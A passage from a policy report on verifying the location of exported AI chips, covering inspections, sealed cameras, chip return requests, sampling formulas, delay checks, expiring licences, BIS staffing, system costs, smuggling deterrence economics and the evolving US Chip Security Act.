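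A careful visit proves that the sampled chips were in the building that day. It shows little about the following week, and nothing about buildings the operator has not declared. In the 1980s, the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later drew on a much wider range of information about each country. Avellar and Grunewald want chip inspections to belong to a similarly broad system.

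### Notice and predictable timing

BIS usually gives notice before it visits a site. A specialist chooses a shipment to check and notifies the foreign government, the company or both, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). An officer then arranges the visit through the US embassy. BIS has to arrange access to buildings in other countries, but the delay gives a dishonest operator time to set up replicas or borrow chips from another site.

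Predictable inspection dates are also a problem. Suppose an operator lends 1,000 chips to a buyer in China for three months. If inspectors always come in February and August, the chips can leave in March and return in June without inspectors noticing. If each of the two visits falls on a random day of the year, the chance that at least one falls within those three months is 1 − 0.75², or about 44 per cent. Inspectors must also sometimes make a third visit, or the operator will know after the second that it is safe until the new year.

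If the host government insists on advance notice, inspectors can still keep the chosen serial numbers secret until they arrive. They can visit all of an operator's sites on the same day, so the operator can't show the same chips twice. They could also demand a signed reply from every chip within an hour of announcing the visit, which would leave little time to move chips.

### Sealed cameras

Nuclear inspectors leave cameras at sites to cover the time between visits. The IAEA houses its cameras in containers that reveal tampering, so the operator cannot secretly open one. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands to confirm that no banned tests took place.

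Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar system for data centres. Each camera would hold a secret key in its hardware so that the verifier could confirm which device had sent the pictures. It would also attach the time and its position to them. Each camera would be in view of another, so anyone who covered or moved one would appear on the other's recording.

Cameras can show that nobody carried a rack out of the room between two visits, but not whether a server is a replica or whether someone opened a case and removed the chips while appearing to do a repair. Inspectors therefore have to identify the chips before camera monitoring begins, and could also seal the cases.

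An operator might replace the live camera feed with AI-generated video. A key inside the camera makes this harder, but someone could still put a screen in front of the lens. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect anything crossing a boundary around guarded items. The operator would then have to fake the data from two kinds of sensor at once.

The equipment is not quite available off the shelf. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary security camera with the hardware needed to store cryptographic keys, but could not confirm that it attaches the time or its position to its recordings.

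### Directed video walkthroughs

In a directed walkthrough, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor elsewhere tells them where to go. The auditor might ask them to open a particular rack, show certain serial numbers or hold up a code issued a moment earlier. Staff could not meet these requests with a recording, and to fake the walkthrough with generated video they would have to produce convincing footage in real time. The method suits sites where the operator can't install fixed cameras, and it is a quick way to follow up a suspicious reading.

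The video walkthrough shows that a room with those racks and labels exists, but staff could be filming in a different building or showing replicas. Location data attached to the video help somewhat, although a cheater can fake satellite signals.

The auditor could link the video to particular chips by asking staff to unplug a server while the chips are answering challenges. If the replies stop at that moment, the chips are probably in the server on the screen. An accomplice in China could defeat this test by watching the same video and unplugging the real server at the same time, so the auditor should also time the replies.

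### Asking for a chip back

A return request, which CNAS proposed in 2023, would let inspectors check a chip without visiting the site. BIS would pick a serial number at random from the registry and order the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. CNAS suggested choosing chips every two weeks.

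Data centres already remove faulty chips, so removing a few more for inspection would add little work. CNAS proposed requesting one chip in 2,000 each year, about a ninth of the chip replacement rate at the University of Illinois. BIS could lend the owner a spare during the inspection. Newer systems would be less convenient because several chips may share a board, and the operator would have to send them all.

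Inspectors can examine the returned chip with their own equipment, away from the operator. A dishonest operator might send a replica, or a different chip marked with the requested serial number, so the offices would need trained staff as well as secure storage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The method's main weakness is its deadline. A server can travel between Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong in less than a day, so a courier might bring a single chip back from China within 48 hours and post it from Malaysia, with a carrier's receipt showing the expected origin. CNAS assumed that returning a chip in time would be either too difficult or easy to detect. The "high" rating therefore seems too favorable for countries with good flights to China. Requesting 50 chips at once would make this much harder, since the smuggler would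 have to find and remove all 50 from working servers.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to check every chip to discover a large loss. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a serial number picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a chip that is present. The chance that every chip in the sample is present shrinks with each further pick. This gives the formula:

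P(detect) = 1 − (1 − share missing)^sample size

| Share missing | Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7 | 96% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% |

The top row corresponds to Megaspeed's reported gap. Seven checks would probably have exposed a gap of that size if inspectors had drawn serial numbers at random from the full list of imports and confirmed each chip's identity. The checks would have shown that chips were missing, but not how many or where they had gone. If inspectors had instead chosen from the chips the operator showed them, no number of checks would have revealed a loss.

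The required sample hardly depends on how many chips the site holds. For a very small site, the formula overstates the number of checks needed, because each chip checked leaves fewer to choose from. If five of 100 chips are missing, 45 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

If inspectors recognise only half of the replicas that stand in for missing chips, a 5 per cent loss is as hard to detect as a 2.5 per cent loss without replicas. The 59 checks then have a 78 per cent chance of detecting the loss, and inspectors need 119 checks to get back to 95 per cent. If they read only labels and recognise no replicas, they will not detect the loss however many chips they sample.

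CNAS applied the same formula to the world's stock of controlled chips, which it put at 1 million in 2023. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 chips (1 per cent) had been smuggled, BIS would need to make 229 checks, or about 460 a year to repeat the test every six months. With a stock of 10 million, the same 10,000 chips are 0.1 per cent, so the number of checks rises roughly tenfold. The calculation treats all chips as equally risky, but CNAS notes that BIS could check trusted cloud companies less often and concentrate on other buyers.

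### What a silent chip means

Delay checks can cover every chip, but they raise many false alarms. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of 1,000,000 chips. Of the diverted chips, 99 per cent no longer reply, and the other 1 per cent pass the check using copied keys or some other method. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the chips that were not diverted do not reply because of faults, repairs or network trouble.

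| | Total | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest chips | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 29,700 |

Only a third of the silent chips are diverted (9,900 ÷ 29,700), although the check catches 99 per cent of diverted chips. Chips that have not been diverted are so much more numerous that even a low fault rate among them produces more alarms than diversion does. If enforcement reduced diversion to 0.1 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of silent chips would be diverted, and an official who treated silence as proof of smuggling would be wrong about 95 per cent of the time.

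Repeating the check filters out temporary faults. If undiverted chips missed each check independently, only 396 would miss two in a row (990,000 × 0.02²), and 96 per cent of the chips that missed both would be diverted. But a broken chip misses every check. If half of the faults last for weeks, about 10,000 undiverted chips miss both checks, and the diverted share rises only to about half. More checks would barely raise it further. The verifier needs repair records, or the broken chips themselves, to distinguish broken chips from diverted ones.

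Grouping the alarms by site helps more. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and smugglers took 500 chips from each of 20 sites. An honest site would have about 20 silent chips, and rarely more than 35 by chance. Each of the 20 dishonest sites would have about 505. If the verifier looked only at those 20 sites, it would have 10,100 silent chips to investigate instead of 29,700, and 98 per cent of the 10,100 would have been diverted.

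A power cut can also silence hundreds of chips at one site, but they normally come back online at the same time. A careful smuggler could take ten chips from every site, raising the usual number of silent chips at each from 20 to about 30. That increase would be hard to detect in a single reading, but the smuggler would need help at 1,000 data centres.

### From a query to a prosecution

Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks continuously and send people only when something looks wrong. Together with CNAS's suggestions and BIS's existing powers, this gives a sequence in which each step needs stronger evidence:

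1. **Query.** The operator receives the serial numbers of the silent chips and has a few days to account for them, for example with repair records. Most false alarms should end here.
2. **Video.** If the answers don't explain the gap, an auditor directs a walkthrough within a day or two, before anyone has time to build convincing replicas.
3. **Visit.** Inspectors check a random sample by attestation and examine any chips that the operator says are broken.
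4. **Halted supplies.** BIS stops further sales to the owner. CNAS suggests a temporary denial order, which bars a company from receiving US exports, if the owner may be planning to buy more chips. This step doesn't require proof of a crime.
5. **Prosecution.** The Justice Department brings charges if investigators can show who diverted the chips and that they knew it was illegal.

A refusal at any step should lead directly to the next step. Otherwise, an operator could avoid discovery by declining the video call. Halting supplies is probably the most useful threat against a company that wants to keep growing, because BIS can do it quickly. Investigating and closing a case, by contrast, generally takes BIS four to five years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The threat of halting supplies is weak against a shell company that has already bought what it wanted.

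BIS has often failed to follow up on what its officers found. It rates each check as favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not finish it, unverified. Of 676 checks concerning Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS's procedures required an investigative lead for every unfavourable result, but seven had none. BIS should also have added the companies in the unverified checks to an internal watch list within days, but it did so on time for only 26 of the 94 checks, and one addition took 706 days.

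A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), examined 642 checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers learned about the open checks from the auditors, partly because BIS's computer system can't send reminders about overdue checks. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations. If BIS handled chips that fail to report in the same way, better detection would mostly add to the number of alerts that nobody follows up.

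### Operating licences that expire

An operating licence could limit a chip's use after a missed check. O'Gara and colleagues describe a digital licence, separate from an export licence, that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. When the operating licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another.

The design has three parts. The licence sets how much work the chip may do. A meter on the chip counts that work, for example in clock cycles, and a throttle cuts the chip's performance when the allowance is used up. An allowance for 30 days of continuous running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would be about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

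The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key that nobody can alter. The licence names one chip, so the owner cannot copy it to others. It also has a sequence number, and the chip rejects numbers it has already used. These measures protect the licence but not the meter or throttle, which an attacker could tamper with directly.

Such a licence does not show where a chip is, so it helps against diversion only if the issuer refuses to renew it until the chip has passed a location check or an inspection. This would shift the burden of proof from BIS to the owner, who would have to show that the chip is where it should be. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value when its allowance ended, even in a country where no inspector could reach it. The method could also suit isolated data centres, because staff could carry in the new licences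 by hand.

The objections are serious:

- **Honest owners would lose chips to errors.** If the issuer refused renewal after one missed check, the 2 per cent fault rate would stop 19,800 honest chips out of a million. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. A longer allowance would give owners time to correct mistakes, but would also give smugglers more use of each chip.
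- **The issuer could misuse its power, as with a remote lock.** O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of sharing the decision among several parties, so that no single government could refuse a renewal.
- **A thief could steal the issuer's key.** Anyone who had it could license every diverted chip.
- **The technology is unfinished.** Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, but those features are commercial extras. Research on licences that could resist an AI chip's own owner has barely begun, and chips already sold may lack the secure memory they need.

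The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that earlier proposals for remote "kill switches" stalled or were weakened because industry worried about cost, reliability and foreign sales. For now, halting the supply of new chips is a more realistic penalty. Expiring licences would make most sense for new chips going to high-risk buyers, with a long allowance and a way to appeal.

### How many inspectors BIS has

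The head of BIS told Congress in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would leave BIS short of resources.

Earlier counts were much lower. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). In June 2025, Kessler proposed increasing the number from 12 to 30, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported. The figure of 25 may include officials with other duties, but Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the 40 extra overseas posts as export control officers, which suggests that most of the existing 25 do similar work.

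In fiscal year 2024, export control officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, covering goods of every kind. At that rate, checking each of the 29,700 silent chips in the example above separately would take about 21 years. The 20 suspicious sites would take only 20 visits, which is why sorting the alarms matters. Even so, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS had only one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

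The Atlantic Council expects location checks to produce millions of data points a day, and says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need dedicated staff to respond to suspicious ones and deal with foreign governments. The agents who would take over confirmed cases are already busy, with an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

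### Accredited private auditors

Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private auditors to do the routine inspections. An importer of AI chips would have to hire one, either as a condition of its export licence or in return for not needing a licence. The auditor would follow a plan approved by BIS and report any evidence of diversion. Candidates include large accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, which already have staff in many countries. A sales contract could let the auditor arrive unannounced, where local law permits, so operators might get less warning than BIS gives them.

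Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often. Over six months, each of the 420 visits would have to cover about 2,400 chips on average. An auditor who sampled 59 of those 2,400 chips would have about a 2 per cent chance of picking a particular missing chip. The estimate therefore seems to depend on auditors finding any loss when they visit, which would take a full count. The estimate is more plausible if hundreds of chips are diverted at a time.

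The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit. That seems low for a full count by several people, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the value of the chips.

Keeping the inspectors honest is harder than paying for the inspections. The importer would hire the auditor, and might prefer one that rarely found anything. Many tachograph workshops took part in fraud despite having official approval. Grunewald would let BIS penalise auditors that failed to carry out their plans. BIS could go further by choosing the auditor for each site and repeating some inspections itself. If it repeated one in ten at random, and an auditor falsified 20 reports, BIS would have an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those inspections.

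Grunewald estimates that running the scheme would take 6 to 14 staff, with high uncertainty. They would mainly check the auditors' work and act on the reports, which is where the two inspector general audits found BIS weakest.

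## What verification costs and when it deters smuggling

Grunewald's auditors would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. Verification also requires a chip registry, seals and trackers, landmark servers, and people to follow up when a chip stops responding. The chips are worth far more. In 2025, rebuilding.tech valued 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $25 billion, not including the servers that house them.

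### The price of delay checks

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of delay checks at under $1 million for firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. They credit both figures to a 2024 paper from IAPS, the institute where Grunewald works. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year.

That paper's headline estimate is much lower, at under $1 million to set up the whole system and maintain it for several years. It assumes several dozen landmarks at most. A footnote, which calls its own arithmetic "extremely tentative", puts each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty servers would therefore cost the following over three years:

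Low: 50 × ($1,500 + 3 × $2,000) = $375,000

High: 50 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $1,125,000

At the footnote's highest running cost, $2.5 million a year would pay for about 385 servers and $12.5 million for about 1,900. The later figures therefore imply a much denser network or more expensive servers. A denser network is plausible, since one study that IAPS cites used 450 landmarks in the United States alone.

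Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also puts the cost of the firmware update at under $1 million, a figure it attributes to Grunewald's colleagues. All these figures come from one institute, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. The firmware could well be cheap because, as AI Frontiers points out, the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks. But the figures for firmware and servers leave out the cost of operators opening their firewalls and of investigating chips that don't respond.

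### CSET's comparison with inspections

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the cost-effectiveness of different methods. They first assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailed-in chips and inventory software fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald rated mailed-in chips more favorably, describing return requests as highly effective.

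The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what inspections and delay checks would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than delay checks. This result doesn't depend on a single guess about prices, but it holds only within the ranges the team chose. It also doesn't confirm IAPS's total, because delay checks could be better value than inspections and still cost far more than $1 million.

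At Grunewald's price of $3,000 a visit, routine inspections would cost no more than the cheapest landmark network. The advantage of delay checks would then be coverage, since landmarks can time every running chip while auditors make 840 visits a year. If a visit cost $30,000, inspections would cost twice as much as the most expensive network. CSET still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious readings.

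### A budget for one million chips

The budget below assumes that the chips are in eight-chip servers at 1,000 sites and stay in use for five years. It divides one-off costs evenly over those years.

| Item | Who pays first | $ million a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry: $5–20 million to build, $2–6 million a year to run | BIS | 3.0–10.0 | Assumed |
| Seals and trackers: $300–1,280 per server | Server builders | 7.5–32.0 | Kenyan device prices; the rest assumed |
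| Delay checks: firmware and landmark servers | Chip designer | 2.7–12.7 | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Network changes: $5,000–20,000 per site | Data centres | 1.0–4.0 | Assumed |
| Auditors: 840 visits at $3,000–30,000 | Data centres | 2.5–25.0 | Low figure from Grunewald; high figure assumed |
| Site staff during visits: $3,000 per visit | Data centres | 2.5 | Assumed |
| Answering queries about silent chips | Data centres | 2.4–9.6 | Assumed |
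| Reviewing the answers | BIS | 0.6–2.4 | Assumed |
| Total | | 22.2–98.2 | |

Over five years, the total cost is $111 to $491 per chip, or 0.4 to 2 per cent of the chip's price. The published figures for delay checks account for only about an eighth of that total.

Seals and trackers are the largest cost. Each server gets one seal and one tracker. Each device is priced at $350 to $500, which is what Kenyan transporters pay for an electronic seal, and monitoring adds $30 a month per device. The low figure assumes that shippers use each device five times and that a journey takes a month. The high figure assumes a single use and a three-month journey. Both include $100 per server to witness the packing, apply the seal and return the devices.

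BIS could save money by tracking only the riskiest shipments. If it required devices on one server in ten, the total cost would fall to between $15 million and $69 million a year.

The cost of follow-up depends on when a chip's failure to reply triggers a query. The budget is based on 10,000 undiverted chips a month developing faults that last for weeks, which leads to 120,000 queries a year. Each query costs the operator $20 to $80 and BIS $5 to $20. If BIS instead sent a daily query about each of the 19,800 undiverted chips that fail to reply in the earlier example, it would send 7.2 million a year. Follow-up would then cost $181 million to $723 million a year, far more than everything else in the budget.

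### Who pays

BIS would pay $3.6 million to $12.4 million a year, chip designers and server builders $10.2 million to $44.7 million, and data centres $8.4 million to $41.1 million. Companies would pay most of the cost because they would do most of the work. The Chip Security Act would similarly require companies, rather than the government, to prove where their chips are, according to the CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill.

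Nvidia already bears some of these costs. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, it requires foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software and is recruiting a vice president of global intelligence to work with its national security team. Epoch AI quotes a report that one broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

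The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. BIS's part of the verification budget would equal 0.8 to 2.8 per cent of that request, and the cost of the whole system, including what companies pay, would equal 5 to 22 per cent. But the request has to fund all of BIS's work, on all kinds of goods. The verification budget also excludes the cost of the agents and prosecutors who would pursue confirmed cases.

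### Delay, lost sales and security risk

Slow procedures could cost more than the equipment. If a $25,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, it loses about $13.70 a day. A one-day delay for a million chips therefore costs $13.7 million, and a two-week delay costs $192 million, more than the highest estimate for the seals and trackers. The real loss would probably be larger, because new chips lose value faster than old ones and the rest of the data centre may sit idle until they arrive.

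Lost sales are harder to estimate. If tracking drove away 1 per cent of buyers, designers would lose $250 million in revenue, more than twice the system's highest annual cost. According to TRT World, Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. This suggests some buyers might object, though when chips are scarce, other customers may buy the chips they refuse. IAPS argues that verification could even increase trade by reducing the need for export bans or licence requirements covering whole countries.

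Monitoring also creates security risks. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found that badly configured copies of an Nvidia monitoring tool were revealing chip models and unique identifiers to anyone on the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that Lava's worldwide sample covered more than 12,000 chips at nearly 300 organisations. Nvidia has since fixed a flaw, also found by Lava, that let an outsider crash the tool.

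A flaw in compulsory firmware could do more damage. If it stopped a million chips for a week, the lost value of the chips alone would be about $96 million, roughly the system's highest annual cost. The budget omits this risk because we have no good basis for estimating its probability. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that the Chip Security Act could do more harm than good. On these figures, he could be right if the system caused long delays or outages, but the direct costs alone are too small to support his claim.

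### When a smuggler breaks even

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $10 million and can resell them in China for $15 million. If customs officers seize one shipment in three, three shipments cost $30 million and the two that arrive sell for $30 million. The smuggler breaks even, and any higher rate of seizure makes the business unprofitable. In general:

break-even probability = 1 − purchase price ÷ resale price

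According to Epoch AI, resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, smuggling would break even on average if the chance of seizure were 33 to 50 per cent. Individual deals vary more widely. In one of Epoch's cases, chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million, so a 22 per cent chance of seizure would have removed the expected profit. In another, chips worth about $50 million resold for $103 million, so it would have taken a 51 per cent chance.

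Transport, bribes and forged papers reduce the smuggler's margin. If they add 20 per cent to the purchase price, the break-even range falls from 33–50 per cent to 20–40 per cent.

Known seizures are far below any of these levels. Malaysian customs found servers together worth about $25 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June and October 2026. Epoch's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $7 billion. If smuggling continued at that rate in 2026, the two finds were about 0.4 per cent of the value smuggled that year. Even if authorities had seized ten times as much without announcing it, smugglers would still have made a large profit.

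### Fines and lost business

A penalty on top of the seizure lowers the break-even probability:

break-even probability = (resale price − purchase price) ÷ (resale price + penalty)

With a $10 million fine in the example above, the probability falls from 33 per cent to 20 per cent, because $5 million ÷ ($15 million + $10 million) = 0.2.

Being cut off from future supplies works like a fine if the company also has a lawful business. For a reseller whose future lawful profits are worth $50 million, losing them lowers the break-even probability to 8 per cent. Losing future smuggling profits does not lower it, because when the probability of seizure is close to break-even, each further shipment earns almost nothing on average.

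A shell company set up for smuggling has no lawful business to lose and can dissolve before anyone collects a fine. The threat of prison could still deter its owners, even at a much lower chance of being caught, unless they live where US prosecutors cannot reach them.

Successful enforcement can also weaken its own deterrent effect, because seizures that make chips scarcer in China may raise the resale price. If chips resell for three times their purchase price, smugglers break even when they lose two shipments in three. The higher price would still deter some buyers, so fewer chips might reach China even if smuggling remained profitable.

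### Detection after the chips reach China

Once the chips are in China and the buyer has paid, finding out about the diversion recovers nothing. US officials cannot seize the chips there, and selling them is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes. The smuggler keeps the full resale price and loses only what a court or BIS can take afterwards. The formula becomes:

break-even probability = (resale price − purchase price) ÷ penalty

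The table compares seizure in transit with detection after delivery. The first figure in each cell is for resale at 1.5 times the purchase price, and the second is for resale at twice the purchase price.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the purchase price | Seizure on the way, plus the penalty | Penalty after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 50% | No deterrence |
| 1 | 20% / 33% | 50% / 100% |
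| 2 | 14% / 25% | 25% / 50% |
| 5 | 8% / 14% | 10% / 20% |

Delay checks usually fall in the right-hand column, because the deadline for a chip's first reply may come weeks or months after delivery. An alarm from a seal or tracker can still lead to a seizure, which helps justify the higher cost of protecting shipments in transit.

Detection alone is also not enough to deter smuggling. Epoch's median assumption is that a quarter of diversion is detected. At that rate, a penalty would have to be two to four times the purchase price to remove the profit if every detected smuggler paid it, and four to eight times if only half did.

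Detecting diversion after one shipment can still prevent later ones. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 chips every three months and diverts them all. If the first 1,000 fail to report and BIS halts supplies before the second delivery, 3,000 of the year's 4,000 chips are never shipped. This works even against a shell company, as long as its owners cannot quickly set up another that passes the seller's checks. Feldgoise similarly describes the aim of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling is impossible.

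### How much smuggling the system must prevent

Over five years, the system would cost $111 million to $491 million, the price of about 4,400 to 19,600 chips. If stopping a diversion is worth the price of the chip, the system has to keep at least that many chips out of China to pay for itself.

| Share of the million chips diverted without the system | Value | Reduction needed at the lowest cost | Reduction needed at the highest cost |
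|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $125 million | 89% | Impossible |
| 1% | $250 million | 44% | Impossible |
| 5% | $1.25 billion | 9% | 39% |
| 10% | $2.5 billion | 4% | 20% |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate. According to The Vanguard USA, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". If that were the share of all exported chips diverted, the system would be hard to justify on this measure. But court cases miss undetected smuggling, and simulations by CNAS (2023) suggested that a concerted effort could yield anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips. The $7 billion estimate for 2025 is more than 15 times BIS's requested budget, although a system covering all exports would cost more than a system covering a million chips.

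A chip's price is also a poor measure of the harm from diverting it. The United States restricts these chips because of what China could do with them, and the designer gets paid even if a smuggler diverts them. If the government valued keeping a chip out of China at $100,000, the required reductions would be a quarter of those in the table.

Whether the system pays for itself depends most on how much smuggling it prevents. The cost estimates differ by a factor of about four, but the system could prevent anywhere from almost none of the smuggling to most of it. Feldgoise calls the size of the deterrent effect "unknowable". If smugglers would otherwise divert 5 per cent of the chips, a system that prevented 40 per cent of that diversion would pay for itself even at the highest cost estimate. A system that prevented only 5 per cent of the diversion would lose money even at the lowest estimate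 and with free landmark servers.

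## US legal requirements, Nvidia's own programme and the objections

No general US rule yet requires location verification for exported AI chips. Exporters need licences for many destinations, and since 19 November 2026 BIS has also regulated the sale of computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would require location verification, but the bill was still before Congress on 4 December. Nvidia has announced its own checks.

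| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced AI chips | Binding | BIS approval for certain destinations, and for companies with a parent in China or another restricted country |
| Remote-access rule | Binding since 19 November 2026; existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence | BIS approval to provide those companies with large amounts of computing power |
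| Chip Security Act | Pending | A way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted |
| Nvidia's measures | Announced 30 November 2026 | Monitoring software at some foreign cloud providers, and site checks |

### The bill's route through Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the bill new urgency and that the committee approved it by voice vote, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page lists a recorded vote of 42–0.

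Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July it was due to be added to the Senate's version along with two other chip export bills, despite significant opposition from the technology industry (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). By November the Senate version contained all three. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* attributes the bills' momentum partly to the Democrats' election victory and partly to scrutiny of Nvidia's leadership, and says the White House had not endorsed the bills.

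On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final package, according to Bloomberg reporter Eastland. He was the last leader whose approval the sponsors needed. Eastland's sources expected the text within days, but Congress still had to pass it. The late agreement made the bills less likely to be removed, because the White House usually lobbies for changes earlier, while the two chambers are reconciling their versions.

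### What the June 2026 text would require

The most recent full House text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which proposed on 28 June to add the measure to the House defence bill. Eastland's sources said negotiators later made minimal changes to the three bills, but the final wording could differ from the June text.

The June text covers AI chips and servers in BIS's controlled categories, and similar products, if companies design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Commerce would decide which companies have to comply, and could leave out contract chipmakers such as TSMC.

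Any covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism". The text does not settle whether this includes a chip that was already installed abroad and never moves again. Commerce could accept any of these mechanisms:

1. **Site audits.** Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the user's approved site.
2. **Company statements.** A company periodically certifies that all the chips are accounted for. The bill calls this an attestation, but it is a statement by a company, not a signed reply from a chip.
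3. **Delay checks.** A trusted landmark server times the chips' replies, which the bill calls "ping-based location verification".
4. **Other methods.** Commerce can approve anything that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, such as China.

One mechanism is enough, and Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The act could therefore take full effect without any chip reporting its location. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing its destination country. The June text would allow such a system but does not require one.

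Company statements suit an American cloud provider that runs its own data centre in Malaysia, because a US company must keep secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Nvidia could not meet that condition for chips it has sold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, accepted statements only from US companies and their subsidiaries. The June text also accepts them from any other company that Commerce considers reliable, but it requires only the US companies to keep secure control of the chips. Commerce would need to close that gap in its rules.

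If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the choice of mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required for covered products | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
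| Decision to require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

The Commerce Department could act sooner. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay checks could be in use within about a year, so the deadline for the basic mechanisms roughly fits that timeline. The wait for stronger mechanisms is harder to justify on technical grounds, because smugglers could have three years to study the first version.

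### How the bill weakened

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it, was stricter and simpler, and would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days. Rehman's (2026) blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* compares that bill with the version the committee approved in March 2026. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, lengthened the deadlines, but gives no evidence.

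| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably verify diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | The final rule may include that duty |
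| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

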